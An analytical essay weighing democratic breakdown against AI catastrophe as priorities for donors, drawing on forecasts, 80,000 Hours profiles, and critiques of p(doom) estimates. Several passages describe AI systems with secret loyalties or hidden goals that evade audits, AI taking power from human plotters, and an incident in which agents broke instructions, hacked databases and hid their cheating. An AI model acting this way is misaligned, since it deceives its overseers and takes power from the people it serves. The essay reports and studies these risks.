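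Even if the essay is right about the danger, conservatives would probably see any campaign funded by the movement's largest donor as work for the Democrats, since that donor is well known for supporting them. Some of the proposed reforms would give conservatives good reason to think so. Making the Senate proportional, for instance, would take power from rural voters, and the essay offers them nothing in return. A commenter on *Averting autocracy in the United States of America* doubted that effective altruists could make much difference, because so many well-funded groups already try to influence American politics.

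### Vance's forecast and its record

Vance wrote in 2023 that most democratic Western countries would probably become fascist dictatorships within a decade, and called this "not a tail risk, but the most likely overall outcome". By fascist dictatorships she meant nationalist regimes that persecute their opponents and hold no meaningful elections, which is much worse than falling just below V-Dem's threshold for democracy.

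As evidence, she cited three widely used measures that showed democracy declining around the world, and the growth of far-right parties even in countries such as Spain and Portugal that people had thought immune. She also said that established democracies usually break down when a populist wins a fair election and then changes the rules piece by piece until the opposition can no longer win.

Commenters extended the same trends and got a much milder result. Ten more years at the rate shown by Freedom House, which rates countries' political freedom, would leave five fewer free countries and seven more unfree ones, out of 195. Western Europe had lost only 0.08 points in a decade on *The Economist*'s ten-point democracy index, and even if the decline became ten times faster, the region would still score above Mexico and Ukraine. One critic also objected that people fear AI for specific causal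 reasons, not only because of rising trends, whereas Vance had given no such reason to expect dictatorship as the default. That is a little unfair, since she did describe a mechanism by which a democracy can fall, but she also needed to show that most democracies would.

Vance's argument was stronger for countries that are already partly authoritarian. When a critic pointed out that Turkey, India and Hungary still held elections with a real opposition, she answered that such hybrid regimes usually turn into full dictatorships. Another commenter objected that she had exaggerated Turkey's case, since betting markets had expected the president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, to lose in May 2023. But a commenter who checked *The Economist*'s list found that a fair proportion of the hybrid regimes of 2012 were authoritarian by 2022, while only three had become democracies.

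Chris Billington then turned the forecast into a Manifold market, *Will the majority of Western democracies cease to be de facto democratic by 2034?* It resolves "yes" if more than half of 30 listed countries drop out of the democratic categories in any edition of *The Economist*'s index up to the one for 2033. Vance accepted this as a statement of her views and bet on "yes", but traders put the probability at only 6%. After a year, none of the 30 had dropped out, and Hungary, one of the two closest to doing so, had risen slightly. But the test is demanding. One trader noted that the United States, France, Italy, Sweden, Austria and every formerly communist country on the list could all drop out, and the answer would still be "no".

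More than three years after Vance wrote, her forecast for the West as a whole looks very unlikely to come true, but her worry about the United States has held up much better. Nord and colleagues recorded the country's largest one-year fall in 2025, and in February 2026 a commenter on *The Dictatorship Problem* withdrew an earlier reply and added that Vance was "more correct than not". Levitsky and Way (2026), in *Competitive Authoritarianism in America*, argue that the country has slid into a system in which the opposition can still win elections but the government uses the state to put it at a disadvantage. They call the slide real but modest, and think it is still reversible. Their assessment is much calmer than Levitsky's remark about the first two months, and what they describe is far from a country without meaningful elections. But it is harsher than the assessment of V-Dem, which still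 classed the United States as an electoral democracy at the end of 2025.

Very low forecasts also did badly. *The U.S. is becoming less stable*, also published in 2023, advised people who thought serious repression or further backsliding in the West was impossible to raise their estimate to 1% per decade. By the end of 2025, the United States had backslid severely.

Although her forecast was above 50%, Vance did not insist on putting democracy first. She expected some readers to see AI as a more serious and more immediate danger, and called this view "very reasonable". But she argued that politics would still affect anyone working on AI, who might have to deal with officials chosen for loyalty rather than competence.

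### Democracy as a precondition for other work

*Benton's quick takes* argues that protecting liberal democracy in America is plausibly the most important issue of all, because an authoritarian America would leave little hope of international cooperation on AI safety or pandemics. *Destabilization of the United States* adds that much of the world's work on both problems takes place in the United States, and that an authoritarian leader would have an incentive to develop AI recklessly to control the population.

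As it stands, the argument applies to anything else AI safety research depends on. Researchers also need food, water and electricity, and a long power cut would stop their work faster than a change of regime would. Yet nobody advises donors who care about AI to build power stations, because the supply is fairly secure and other people already pay for it.

To call democracy a precondition for other work is to claim only that a breakdown would destroy a large fraction, *d*, of that work's value. The value of an effort to prevent breakdown also depends on how much it lowers the probability of breakdown, Δ. On average, the effort saves Δ × *d* of the value of the other work. If a breakdown would halve the value of AI safety work, and the effort lowers the risk by one percentage point, the saving is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5%. For a field whose work is worth $1 billion, that comes to $5 million, so someone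 who cared only about AI should pay for the effort if it costs $1 million but not if it costs $50 million. Losing electricity would also destroy nearly all the value of other work, so *d* is close to 1, but a donor can hardly change that risk, so Δ is close to zero.

Even that is open to dispute. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits to nuclear weapons and both supported the eradication of smallpox, although the Soviet Union was a dictatorship. A commenter on *Destabilization of the United States* argued that whether America was democratic would make little difference in a reckless AI race between countries. The essay itself says the most serious effect would be on climate change, which Ord considers a hundred times less likely than AI to cause an existential catastrophe.

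Defenders have a good answer to the comparison with food and water. Those supplies are not visibly failing, whereas V-Dem's score for American democracy has fallen sharply since 2023. Governments also normally repair broken water systems, but they may not want to restore limits on their own power. *Averting autocracy in the United States of America* warns that the damage from democratic breakdown could last a long time and harm many other causes at once.

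The writers who make this case have much less to offer on what donors could do. *Destabilization of the United States* estimates, very roughly, that Americans spend $278 on the culture war for every dollar they spend on reducing polarization. That suggests neglect, but the essay also says that a dollar spent on stirring up hostility probably achieves more than a dollar spent on calming it, which makes the problem look harder to solve. Its favoured remedy is for activists from left and right to campaign together for ballot initiatives on reforms such as ranked-choice voting, where voters list candidates in order of preference. One commenter, who had studied voting methods, replied that the single-winner form of ranked-choice voting is among the least effective at discouraging polarizing candidates. The essay expresses very low confidence in most of its other proposals and mainly asks funders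 to investigate further. Benton also worries that the problem is not very tractable, and suggests starting by studying how people have fought authoritarian regimes before.

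## The case for treating the two risks as one problem

Democratic breakdown and AI catastrophe could each bring about the other, though donors who rank one above the other usually treat them as separate dangers. Advanced AI might let a few people take over a democracy that they could never have taken over with only human helpers. A country that had lost its democracy might develop AI more recklessly, or put it in the hands of a ruler who would misuse it. If these links are strong, some work protects against both dangers, and asking which is larger is less useful.

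### How AI could make it easier to seize power

Rulers depend on soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy going, so each of these groups can hold a ruler back by refusing. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this limit, because systems that obey one person could replace the people who might refuse. They focus on AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and cyberattacks. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to use it for a coup, even in an established democracy.

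Some of these systems might be openly loyal to one person. A head of state could insist that military AI put presidential orders above the law. Competition with other countries might push an army into using such systems before it had adequate safeguards. Strikes and protests would then lose much of their force, since the ruler would no longer need the people taking part. The ruler could also replace the supporters who had helped with the coup.

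The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might arrange for its systems to serve him or her while appearing to serve everyone else. Those systems could pass the loyalty on to later ones they help build, including some that governments buy for their armies. Researchers have already trained AI systems to hide their goals, although *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the existing examples as very basic and easy to detect.

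Both dangers grow if only a few people can use the best systems. Once AI can do AI research, the leading project might pull far ahead of its rivals, and outside inspectors with weaker tools could struggle to find a hidden loyalty in its products.

The history of coups supports this argument only in part. Very small groups have seized power without AI. Sixty troops removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981, according to 80,000 Hours. The plotters needed few active helpers, but they needed the rest of the army to stay out of it, whether from fear of bloodshed or because nobody could tell who was winning. AI would therefore have to weaken the people who might resist, as well as replace the people who help. It might do so if automated forces made resistance hopeless or the plotters could keep everyone confused for long enough. But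 coups almost never happen in mature democracies, so past cases can't show how much easier AI would make them there.

The profile is about AI-enabled power concentration, in which a small group of people use AI to gain large and unchecked power over everyone else. At the extreme, a handful of people would make every important decision about the future. This is a larger problem than a coup in one country, which would still leave the rest of the world outside the plotters' control. Besides coups, the profile describes two slower routes to such concentration.

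One link between the two risks is economic. Large undertakings have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 at its peak. Governments also have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work, pay taxes and seldom rebel. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would disappear. Elections might continue, but society could change so fast between them that voting made little difference. One company or country might even become richer than the rest of the world combined. That is a long way off, since even Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, has sales equal to only about 0.6% of world output. 80,000 Hours thinks that a company or country would first need more than half of world output, and would then have to forgo trade and keep its technology from spreading.

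The other slow route is through information. As people come to rely on AI for advice, the companies that build it could slant what users learn about the companies' own power. 80,000 Hours calls this the least studied of the three routes and doubts that it would lead to extreme concentration of power without the other two.

A country far along either of the slower routes might still count as a democracy on V-Dem's scale, with parties competing in elections that looked free and fair. Forecasts of democratic breakdown could therefore miss some of the most worrying cases.

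### Why power might stay spread out

80,000 Hours sets out arguments against its own case. AI may turn out less powerful than expected, or rivals may quickly catch up with the leading developer. In one survey it cites, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the full automation of all occupations at 2116. People who hold power today would also fight hard to keep it, and nearly everyone else would have reason to side with them against a would-be dictator.

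The fear of AI going wrong can also deter people from using it to seize power. They would have to trust the AI not to turn on them, and a sensible plotter would hesitate if AI systems often pursued goals their makers had not intended. Making AI more obedient could therefore lower the risk that AI takes over and raise the risk that a person does, unless developers also trained it to refuse orders to help someone seize power.

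Some people think life under concentrated power could be tolerable, because AI might make everyone rich and a ruler who could never lose power would have less reason to silence or torture opponents. 80,000 Hours isn't persuaded, because people who are willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and a ruler with nothing to fear would also have no reason to keep promises.

Efforts to prevent AI-enabled coups could also make them more likely. Publicity might give ambitious people the idea, or persuade them to seize power before somebody else does. Closer government oversight of AI companies may make a coup harder for company bosses but easier for officials. A commenter on the post announcing *AI-Enabled Coups* suggested that leaders who took the warning seriously might put their own allies in charge of the AI companies. Partly for this reason, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep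 the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly.

Another objection is that the forces concentrating power may be too strong to stop. 80,000 Hours answers that nobody knows yet, because so few people have tried. It counted only a few dozen people working on the problem and, as of September 2025, one public grant programme, worth $4 million.

Rose Hadshar wrote the profile and co-wrote the report on coups, so the agreement between the two works is weaker evidence than it looks. The profile also doesn't estimate how likely extreme concentration is, and says only that the probability is high enough to be very concerning.

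### The probability of stable totalitarianism

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024) had earlier given a number for a narrower outcome, a regime that demands complete obedience from everyone and lasts for many thousands of years. No totalitarian regime has come near that, and most have survived a few decades at most. In a 2005 post on the economics website Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether such regimes are short-lived by nature or by accident. Hitler lost a war, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death.

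Regimes can fall because rivals defeat them, subjects resist or dictators die, and AI could in principle remove each of these causes. A state with much better AI than its rivals might conquer or intimidate them. Automated surveillance could find resistance groups before they grew. And a dictator could leave an AI system in charge of the army and the police, with instructions to pursue the same goals forever.

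80,000 Hours estimates the chance of this, over roughly the next century, in three steps:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Future technology makes permanent rule technically possible | 25% |
| If so, a leader or group tries to use it that way | 25% |
| If someone tries, they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed | 5% |

The product is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.3125%, or 1 in 320. (The profile gives 1 in 330, apparently because it rounded to 0.3% first.) 80,000 Hours calls itself very unsure about all three inputs and invites readers to try their own, which change the answer a great deal:

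| Change to the inputs | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| Technically possible: 80% | 1.0% |
| Someone tries: 90% | 1.1% |
| The attempt succeeds: 25% | 1.6% |
| All three of these changes | 18% |
| Much lower inputs (10%, 10% and 1%) | 0.01% |

The last step, the chance of success, matters most. If it is 5%, the result can't exceed 5%, even for someone who is certain that the technology will exist and that somebody will try to use it.

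The 25% chance that someone tries looks too low. The same profile describes rulers who spent heavily on trying to live longer, from Chinese emperors to Kazakhstan's Nursultan Nazarbayev. It also predicts that authoritarian governments will be around for decades at least. If permanent rule became possible and stayed possible for much of a century, it would be surprising if nobody attempted it, and there might well be several attempts. If there were five independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 23%, and the overall risk would be 5.7%. Real attempts would not be independent, however, since a failed one would put everybody else on guard.

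The wording of the last step also seems to exclude a regime that makes itself permanent inside one large country without ever gaining an advantage over its foreign rivals. 80,000 Hours suggests that this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the distant future. Including this case would raise the probability but lower the average severity, because the rest of humanity would remain free.

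The 5% figure is low partly because it rests on the assumption that most of the world would resist. If people took the low figure as a reason not to resist, that assumption would no longer hold.

In a 2008 book chapter, Caplan put the chance at 5% that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. In a post on Econlib (2008), he called such an outcome probably more likely than most people think. At a constant rate, a 5% risk over ten centuries is about 0.5% per century, which is close to the 0.3% from 80,000 Hours.

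The closeness is partly luck. 80,000 Hours bases its figure mainly on AI, so most of the danger would fall in the period when AI first makes permanent rule possible, and a constant rate would describe it badly. Caplan's estimate depends mainly on how many countries there are. He lowers his 5% to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall during the thousand years, and raises it to 25% if the number falls to one. (He can't have thought a single world state more than 20% likely, since a 20% chance of a 25% risk already contributes the whole 5%.) He also thought cheap genetic screening for personality would lower the risk to 3% with reproductive freedom, but raise it to 10% with extensive government regulation.

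Caplan's figures give reason to doubt that the same work will always protect against both dangers. A strong global authority could stop reckless AI projects everywhere, but it would also be the most valuable thing for a tyrant to capture, and no free country would remain outside it to oppose him. Caplan fears that alarm about catastrophes will lead governments to create such an authority. 80,000 Hours accepts that this danger is serious but thinks some international enforcement may be necessary, and admits that it does not know how to weigh the danger against the need for enforcement.

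### Why 80,000 Hours ranks the two differently

80,000 Hours lists AI-enabled power concentration among the world's most pressing problems. It ranks stable totalitarianism lower, and its forum post announcing the totalitarianism profile called the problem an "emerging challenge", meaning one that could be extremely pressing but is still poorly understood. The two profiles describe different events, which may partly explain the difference in ranking, though the organisation may also have become more worried about dictators between 2024 and 2025.

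Stable totalitarianism requires a regime that oppresses its subjects and lasts for many thousands of years. Power concentration could involve a company or a government, and the people in charge might be kind. It would probably last a long time, but it doesn't have to be permanent. If a small group used AI to set up a stable totalitarian regime, that would also be power concentration, but power could become concentrated in many other ways. Power concentration is therefore more likely than stable totalitarianism and, on average, less harmful.

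Probability seems to explain most of the difference in rank. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2024 that if stable totalitarianism wasn't one of the most important problems, this might be only because it seemed less likely than some other catastrophes. Neglect can't explain the difference, since 80,000 Hours knew of nobody working wholly on stable totalitarianism but a few dozen people working on power concentration. The two profiles also differ on what people can do. The stable totalitarianism profile says that totalitarian rule has usually ended through wars, resistance movements and failed successions, which individuals can hardly influence. The later profile, on power concentration, points to practical measures such as checking AI systems for hidden loyalties. Without a probability for power concentration, readers can't tell how much each of these differences contributed to the ranking.

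### How democratic breakdown could raise the risk from AI

In the other direction, democratic breakdown could act as a risk factor for AI catastrophe. Ord measures a risk factor by how much existential risk would fall if the factor were removed. His main example is war between great powers. In *The Precipice*, he guessed that about a tenth of this century's existential risk would disappear if people could be sure that no such war would happen. On that estimate, great-power war contributes more than most of the individual risks in his table.

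One way to measure the harm of democratic breakdown is by its effect on the chance of an existential AI catastrophe. Suppose that chance is 10% if a country stays democratic and 12% if it does not, and that breakdown has a 20% chance. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 10.4%, so the possibility of breakdown adds 0.4 percentage points. But if autocracy would cut the risk to 9%, the possibility of breakdown would lower the overall chance to 9.8%. Nobody has measured this effect, and informed people disagree about whether breakdown would raise or lower the risk.

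The most direct reason to think democratic breakdown would raise the risk of AI catastrophe is that it would weaken oversight. 80,000 Hours wants AI companies to disclose what their systems can do and whistleblowers to have stronger protection. Where a system is too dangerous to release, it wants bodies such as Congress and independent auditors to have access, so that no single actor has far better AI than everyone else. These measures work only if someone is free to object. A legislature that does whatever the president wants could still receive the disclosures but would be unlikely to act on them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose on the way to seizing power.

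If a ruler chose officials for their loyalty, as Vance feared, those officials might be slow to warn that a favoured AI project was dangerous. Such a ruler would presumably want loyal AI systems too, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about military AI that answers to one person.

Breakdown could also make it harder for countries to trust each other. If a government has silenced its press and courts, its rivals have fewer ways to check whether it is keeping a promise to slow AI development. 80,000 Hours adds that the struggle to concentrate power could lead leaders to take risks with AI because they fear what will happen if they lose. But the Cold War arms agreements did not depend on both sides being democracies, so this is the weakest of the three reasons unless breakdown also makes a government more aggressive or secretive about AI.

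### How autocracy could lower the risk

Some people who fear extinction from AI above everything else draw the opposite conclusion. An autocrat who understood the danger could order every developer in the country to stop, without persuading a legislature or an electorate. Voters often punish politicians for restricting things they enjoy. This is one reason American fuel taxes are so low, and AI products may become as popular as large cars.

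The comparison with fuel taxes is weaker than it looks, because Western European democracies tax fuel heavily. The United States took control of its railways during the First World War and remained a democracy, so a government can take over an industry in an emergency without abolishing fair elections. An autocrat's power to stop AI development would help only if the autocrat wanted to use it, and *Destabilization of the United States* predicts the opposite.

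80,000 Hours accepts that concentrated power could reduce several dangers. A developer with no competitors would feel less pressure to cut corners on safety. If one country held all the power, great-power war would end, and if only one actor had dangerous AI, terrorists could not use it to make biological weapons. But the loss of democracy in a single country would bring few of these benefits. Its AI companies might still compete with each other, and its government would still compete with foreign governments. Most of the benefits require control of the whole world, and Caplan thinks lasting tyranny is most likely under that same condition.

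80,000 Hours leaves open whether power concentration would increase or reduce other AI risks overall, but argues that regulation, international agreements and technical research could reduce those risks without a dictator.

### Whether democracy is the safest system

The philosophers Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, go further and argue that nobody currently knows which political systems minimise existential risk. It is impossible to compare how well different systems coped with an existential catastrophe once one has happened, so they look at how well a system makes informed, rational and far-sighted decisions in general. They find three weaknesses in democracy:

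- Voters know little about politics, because one vote rarely changes anything and learning takes effort.
- Voters have little reason to think about politics rationally, and their friends may even punish them for changing their minds.
- Politicians who want to win the next election favour policies with visible benefits now, and leave the costs to people who cannot vote yet.

Porter and Gibbons acknowledge that psychology makes people short-sighted under any government, but they think elections make this worse. They cite many democracies' poor response to COVID-19, though they note that most other governments would have been just as unprepared for a much deadlier disease.

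Porter and Gibbons address their argument to the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for society if they did not know their own place in it, including which generation they belonged to. Rawls thought they would insist on equal political rights for everyone. Porter and Gibbons reply that such people would also worry about existential risk, and so would have some reason not to make democracy compulsory before trying the alternatives. They compare the choice to betting on several horse races when you know little about the horses and have just seen one limp past with three legs in casts. The other horses might be in even worse shape, but without any reason to think so, it would be rash to expect the injured one to win every race.

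Porter and Gibbons's argument offers very little support for autocracy. The systems they want to permit would protect freedom of conscience and other basic liberties. They mention giving better-informed people more influence, or choosing decision-makers by lottery instead of by election. They explicitly exclude arbitrary and autocratic government. They also grant that existing democracies arguably perform better than existing non-democracies, although they doubt that democracy itself is the reason.

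Their criticisms apply unevenly to AI. Voters probably find the technical details of AI hard to follow. But the charge of short-sightedness is strongest for dangers such as large asteroids, which may not threaten humanity for millions of years. If dangerous AI could arrive within the next few years, as some developers expect, politicians who ignore it now may still be in office when they have to face the results. These points give good reason to doubt that every democracy handles AI well, but almost no reason to expect a breakdown to improve matters. Breakdown might still make little difference to AI safety work, and anyone who wants to prevent it for the sake of that work should give this possibility some weight.

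### Would a human takeover prevent an AI takeover?

In the post announcing the report, Davidson called AI-enabled coups comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected. He thinks one person ruling the whole world might be worse than AI ruling it. But he added that the case for working on coups would be strong even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover.

A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* objected that, on this last assumption, preventing coups could do harm. Suppose an AI takeover destroys all the value of the future and a human takeover destroys 10% of it. If a human takeover ends the competition that makes AI dangerous, it replaces the risk of losing everything with a certain loss of 10%. Anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover above 10% should then prefer the human takeover.

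Another commenter replied that the 10% threshold uses the wrong probability. A plotter who relies on AI to seize a country gives the AI an excellent opportunity to keep the power for itself. If the AI hands the power over as instructed, it was probably trustworthy already, so an AI takeover was not very likely anyway. For example, someone might put the chance of an AI takeover at 20% overall, but at only 5% in the cases where a coup would succeed. A successful coup would then replace an expected loss of 5% with a certain loss of 10%. The attempt might also cause the AI takeover it was supposed to prevent.

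The first commenter was not convinced. AI systems with their own goals might leave a human leader in place while people were still useful to them, then take over later. The international race might also continue after a coup in one country, unless that country was already far enough ahead to end it by force.

Davidson agreed that work against coups should not raise the risk of an AI takeover, and argued that people should judge each measure separately. Outside audits, for instance, could reveal both a system that secretly serves its maker and a system with harmful goals of its own, so a company would need only one set of audits to guard against both. This is the best practical argument for treating the two risks together, though it does not extend to protections for democracy such as electoral reform, which would do little to reveal a hidden goal in an AI system.

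### Counting the same takeover twice

If a president used AI to end fair elections and then to rule the world permanently, one forecaster might record a democratic breakdown and another an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and both would be right. But anyone who added the two forecasts would count the same event twice. If a 20% forecast of breakdown and a 10% forecast of AI catastrophe each include the same two percentage points of risk, the chance that at least one of them happens is 28%, not 30%. The error in expected harm could be much larger than the error in probability, because those two points might account for nearly all the lasting harm expected from breakdown.

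The two risks probably overlap substantially in the most extreme cases. 80,000 Hours says that most plausible routes to stable totalitarianism, and possibly all of them, use advanced AI. The overlap is much smaller for ordinary democratic breakdowns, which politicians have brought about for generations without AI, and for catastrophes in which AI kills everyone without any human taking power first.

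To avoid the error, forecasters need to give takeovers in which people use AI a separate entry and leave them out of the entries for breakdown and AI catastrophe. But some cases will not fit clearly into any entry. 80,000 Hours says there is no clean distinction between power concentrated in human hands and in AI systems, and expects many scenarios to involve both. In the commenters' example, AI systems keep a human leader in office because that makes it easier to deal with other countries, and the leader believes he is in charge. One forecaster could call this a human takeover and another an AI takeover, even if they agree on everything that happens.

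Existing estimates rarely specify whether rulers who use AI to stay in power forever count as an AI risk or a totalitarianism risk. If Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for unaligned AI already includes them, adding the 0.3% estimate for stable totalitarianism would count much of that risk twice. If it does not, leaving out the 0.3% would make the total slightly too low.

Risk factors create a similar problem. If a democratic breakdown leads to reckless AI development and then to extinction, the harm of extinction is already part of the expected harm of AI catastrophe. Counting it again as a harm of breakdown would make the combined total too high. But a donor deciding whether to fund work against breakdown should count it, because preventing the breakdown would also prevent the extinction.

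## The case against ranking them by expected harm

Some critics object to ranking the two risks by expected harm at all. Many of them think that nobody knows the probability of AI catastrophe well enough to use it. Others accept rough probabilities but object to multiplying a tiny one by a vast loss, because the least reliable number then determines the answer. Still others doubt that lost freedom, lost lives and lost generations can be measured in a common unit.

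### Can anyone justify a probability for AI extinction?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: with past cases, a reliable model, or a record of good judgement. They think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

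Past cases are a good basis for forecasts when there are many of them. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone could check his sums against the same records, as *Not Even Wrong*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, points out. Political events are harder to forecast this way because people can disagree about which past cases are similar. A Greek exit from the euro, for example, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. None of these comparisons shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI, or whether people would lose control of it.

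A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin farming everywhere. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no equivalent physics to work from. Some assume that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a brain, but that only helps to predict when such AI might arrive. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, modelled the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI and got a best estimate of 1.6%, but warned that averages mislead when the inputs could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Such a model shows where the uncertainty lies, but the modeller still has to guess the probability of each step.

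The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, high estimates of AI risk from AI experts were at least a hundred times as large as low estimates from superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that forecasters' records can show whom to trust, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI and records can't reveal who exaggerates rare risks.

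In a thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, and so gives a one-in-a-million event ten thousand times its true probability. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 1% floor changes only one forecast in a hundred, and barely affects the score when it does. Under the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the better forecaster would need about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would still take about a hundred million.

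The example shows that forecasters could overestimate risk without anyone noticing, but it doesn't show that real forecasters do. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that they do, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to join the field and to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons to expect underestimates less persuasive, and set them aside because they think the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom.

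Estimates of the risk of democratic breakdown can draw on the dozens of countries that have gone through it. But a permanent worldwide tyranny has never happened, so an estimate for that is open to the same objection as one for AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also object only to using such forecasts in public policy, and accept that companies and other private decision-makers may find them helpful. A donor choosing between the two causes restricts nobody's freedom and owes the public no justification, although the forecasts are no more reliable for a donor than for a legislator.

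### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, and added a distinction. Early that year, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and more measurements could settle the question. A 10% chance of nuclear war within a decade is different, because it mostly reflects choices people haven't made yet. They put catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals in the same group as the asteroid. They call it "speculative", meaning that further research might show that the true risk is zero.

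They also think the effects of policy are too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis, since limiting access to AI might make a catastrophe more likely. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, they wrote that a restriction needs an especially strong justification when it responds to predicted harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Narayanan still included existential threats among the "valid things to worry about" in a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, while predicting that AI would change the world over decades.

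*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in the Breakthrough Journal, describes how AI agents in the Hugging Face incident broke instructions, hacked outside databases and hid their cheating after OpenAI had deliberately switched off powerful safeguards. It recommends examining how a disaster could happen instead of arguing about one overall probability. The incident shows that agents can apply cheating learned in training to a real target, but it doesn't show how likely extinction is.

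### The number behind a refusal

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people who refuse to give a number are still using one. Suppose a safety rule would do as much harm as 100,000 deaths and would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills 800 million people. The rule does more good than harm if the risk is above 1 in 4,000. A legislator who accepts those figures but votes against the rule because the danger is too remote must think the risk is below 1 in 4,000.

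Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving a number. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist because she put the risk of AI doom at only 15%. They remarked that this was about a thousand times higher than they would accept from an optimist, which implies a threshold of roughly 0.015%, or 1 in 6,700. This is their threshold for optimism, not necessarily their own estimate, but they could hardly set it without some idea of which probabilities are low. Similarly, the AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that extinction by AI was like aliens landing tomorrow, which nobody worries about because its probability seems "fairly low".

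*AI as Normal Technology* says that if AI is a normal technology, then democratic backsliding, surveillance, inequality and other harms that AI could worsen are far more important than the catastrophic risks. This ranking is conditional, so anyone who acts on it needs a view on how likely AI is to be a normal technology.

Molly Hickman (2024) argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that stating probabilities openly also lets people track who predicts AI progress accurately. (She disclosed that she worked for Metaculus.) Her argument is stronger for progress over the next few years than for extinction, which would leave nobody to check the forecasts.

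These replies show that a decision can depend on a probability nobody has stated, but they don't make that probability reliable. A vote against the safety rule reveals only an upper limit on the probability the legislator assumed, and perhaps not even that if the legislator was mainly defending people's freedom. Uncertainty counts against confident sceptics too. A reader of the 2024 essay asked how it could call the risk unknowable and also say that restricting AI development would probably increase that risk.

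Two forecasts are hard to compare if they make different assumptions about prevention, however careful the forecasters were. The 5% chance that 80,000 Hours gives an attempt at permanent rule, for example, depends partly on people resisting it, and a low forecast of democratic breakdown may also depend on resistance.

### Pascal's mugging

Even someone who accepts rough probabilities may not want to multiply them by enormous losses. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a mugger who threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the victim pays. The threat is almost certainly a lie, but if the number is large enough, the expected loss from ignoring the threat exceeds any amount the victim could be carrying. Yudkowsky wrote that he had no satisfactory answer.

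Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turns the problem into a dialogue between an unarmed mugger and the mathematician Blaise Pascal. The mugger first promises to return tomorrow with 2,000 times the money in Pascal's wallet. Pascal refuses because he doubts that the man has so much, and the more the mugger promises, the less Pascal believes him. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers extra days of happy life instead. Pascal puts the chance that he has such powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, which makes the expected gain 100 days. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, so he hands it over.

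Pascal loses because he states a fixed probability before he hears the offer, so the mugger can make the reward as large as he needs. Longtermist calculations can have a similar weakness. If the future could hold 10 quadrillion lives, a grant that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a trillion saves 10,000 lives in expectation. If the reduction is one in a quadrillion, it saves 10. Nobody has evidence that could show which reduction is right, yet a donor's choice between AI and democracy may depend on which one they assume.

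People who work on AI risk reply that their probabilities are much higher than those in Pascal's mugging. One commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* recalled that many people had dismissed longtermism as mathematical blackmail, and that the argument changed when supporters began to stress that the probability was not minuscule. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging* compares work on AI risk to voting, which people consider reasonable although one vote rarely decides an election.

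This answers the objection for a whole society. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, a government that spends money on prevention is not giving in to a mugger. An individual donor has a weaker case, because the chance that one donation prevents the catastrophe is far below 1%. Voters face tiny chances too, but past elections give some idea of how often the result is close. Realistic probabilities don't fully remove the problem. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger claims no magical powers and asks only for a pint of beer, arguing from plausible facts about the distant future and the very slight chance that an everyday act could affect it.

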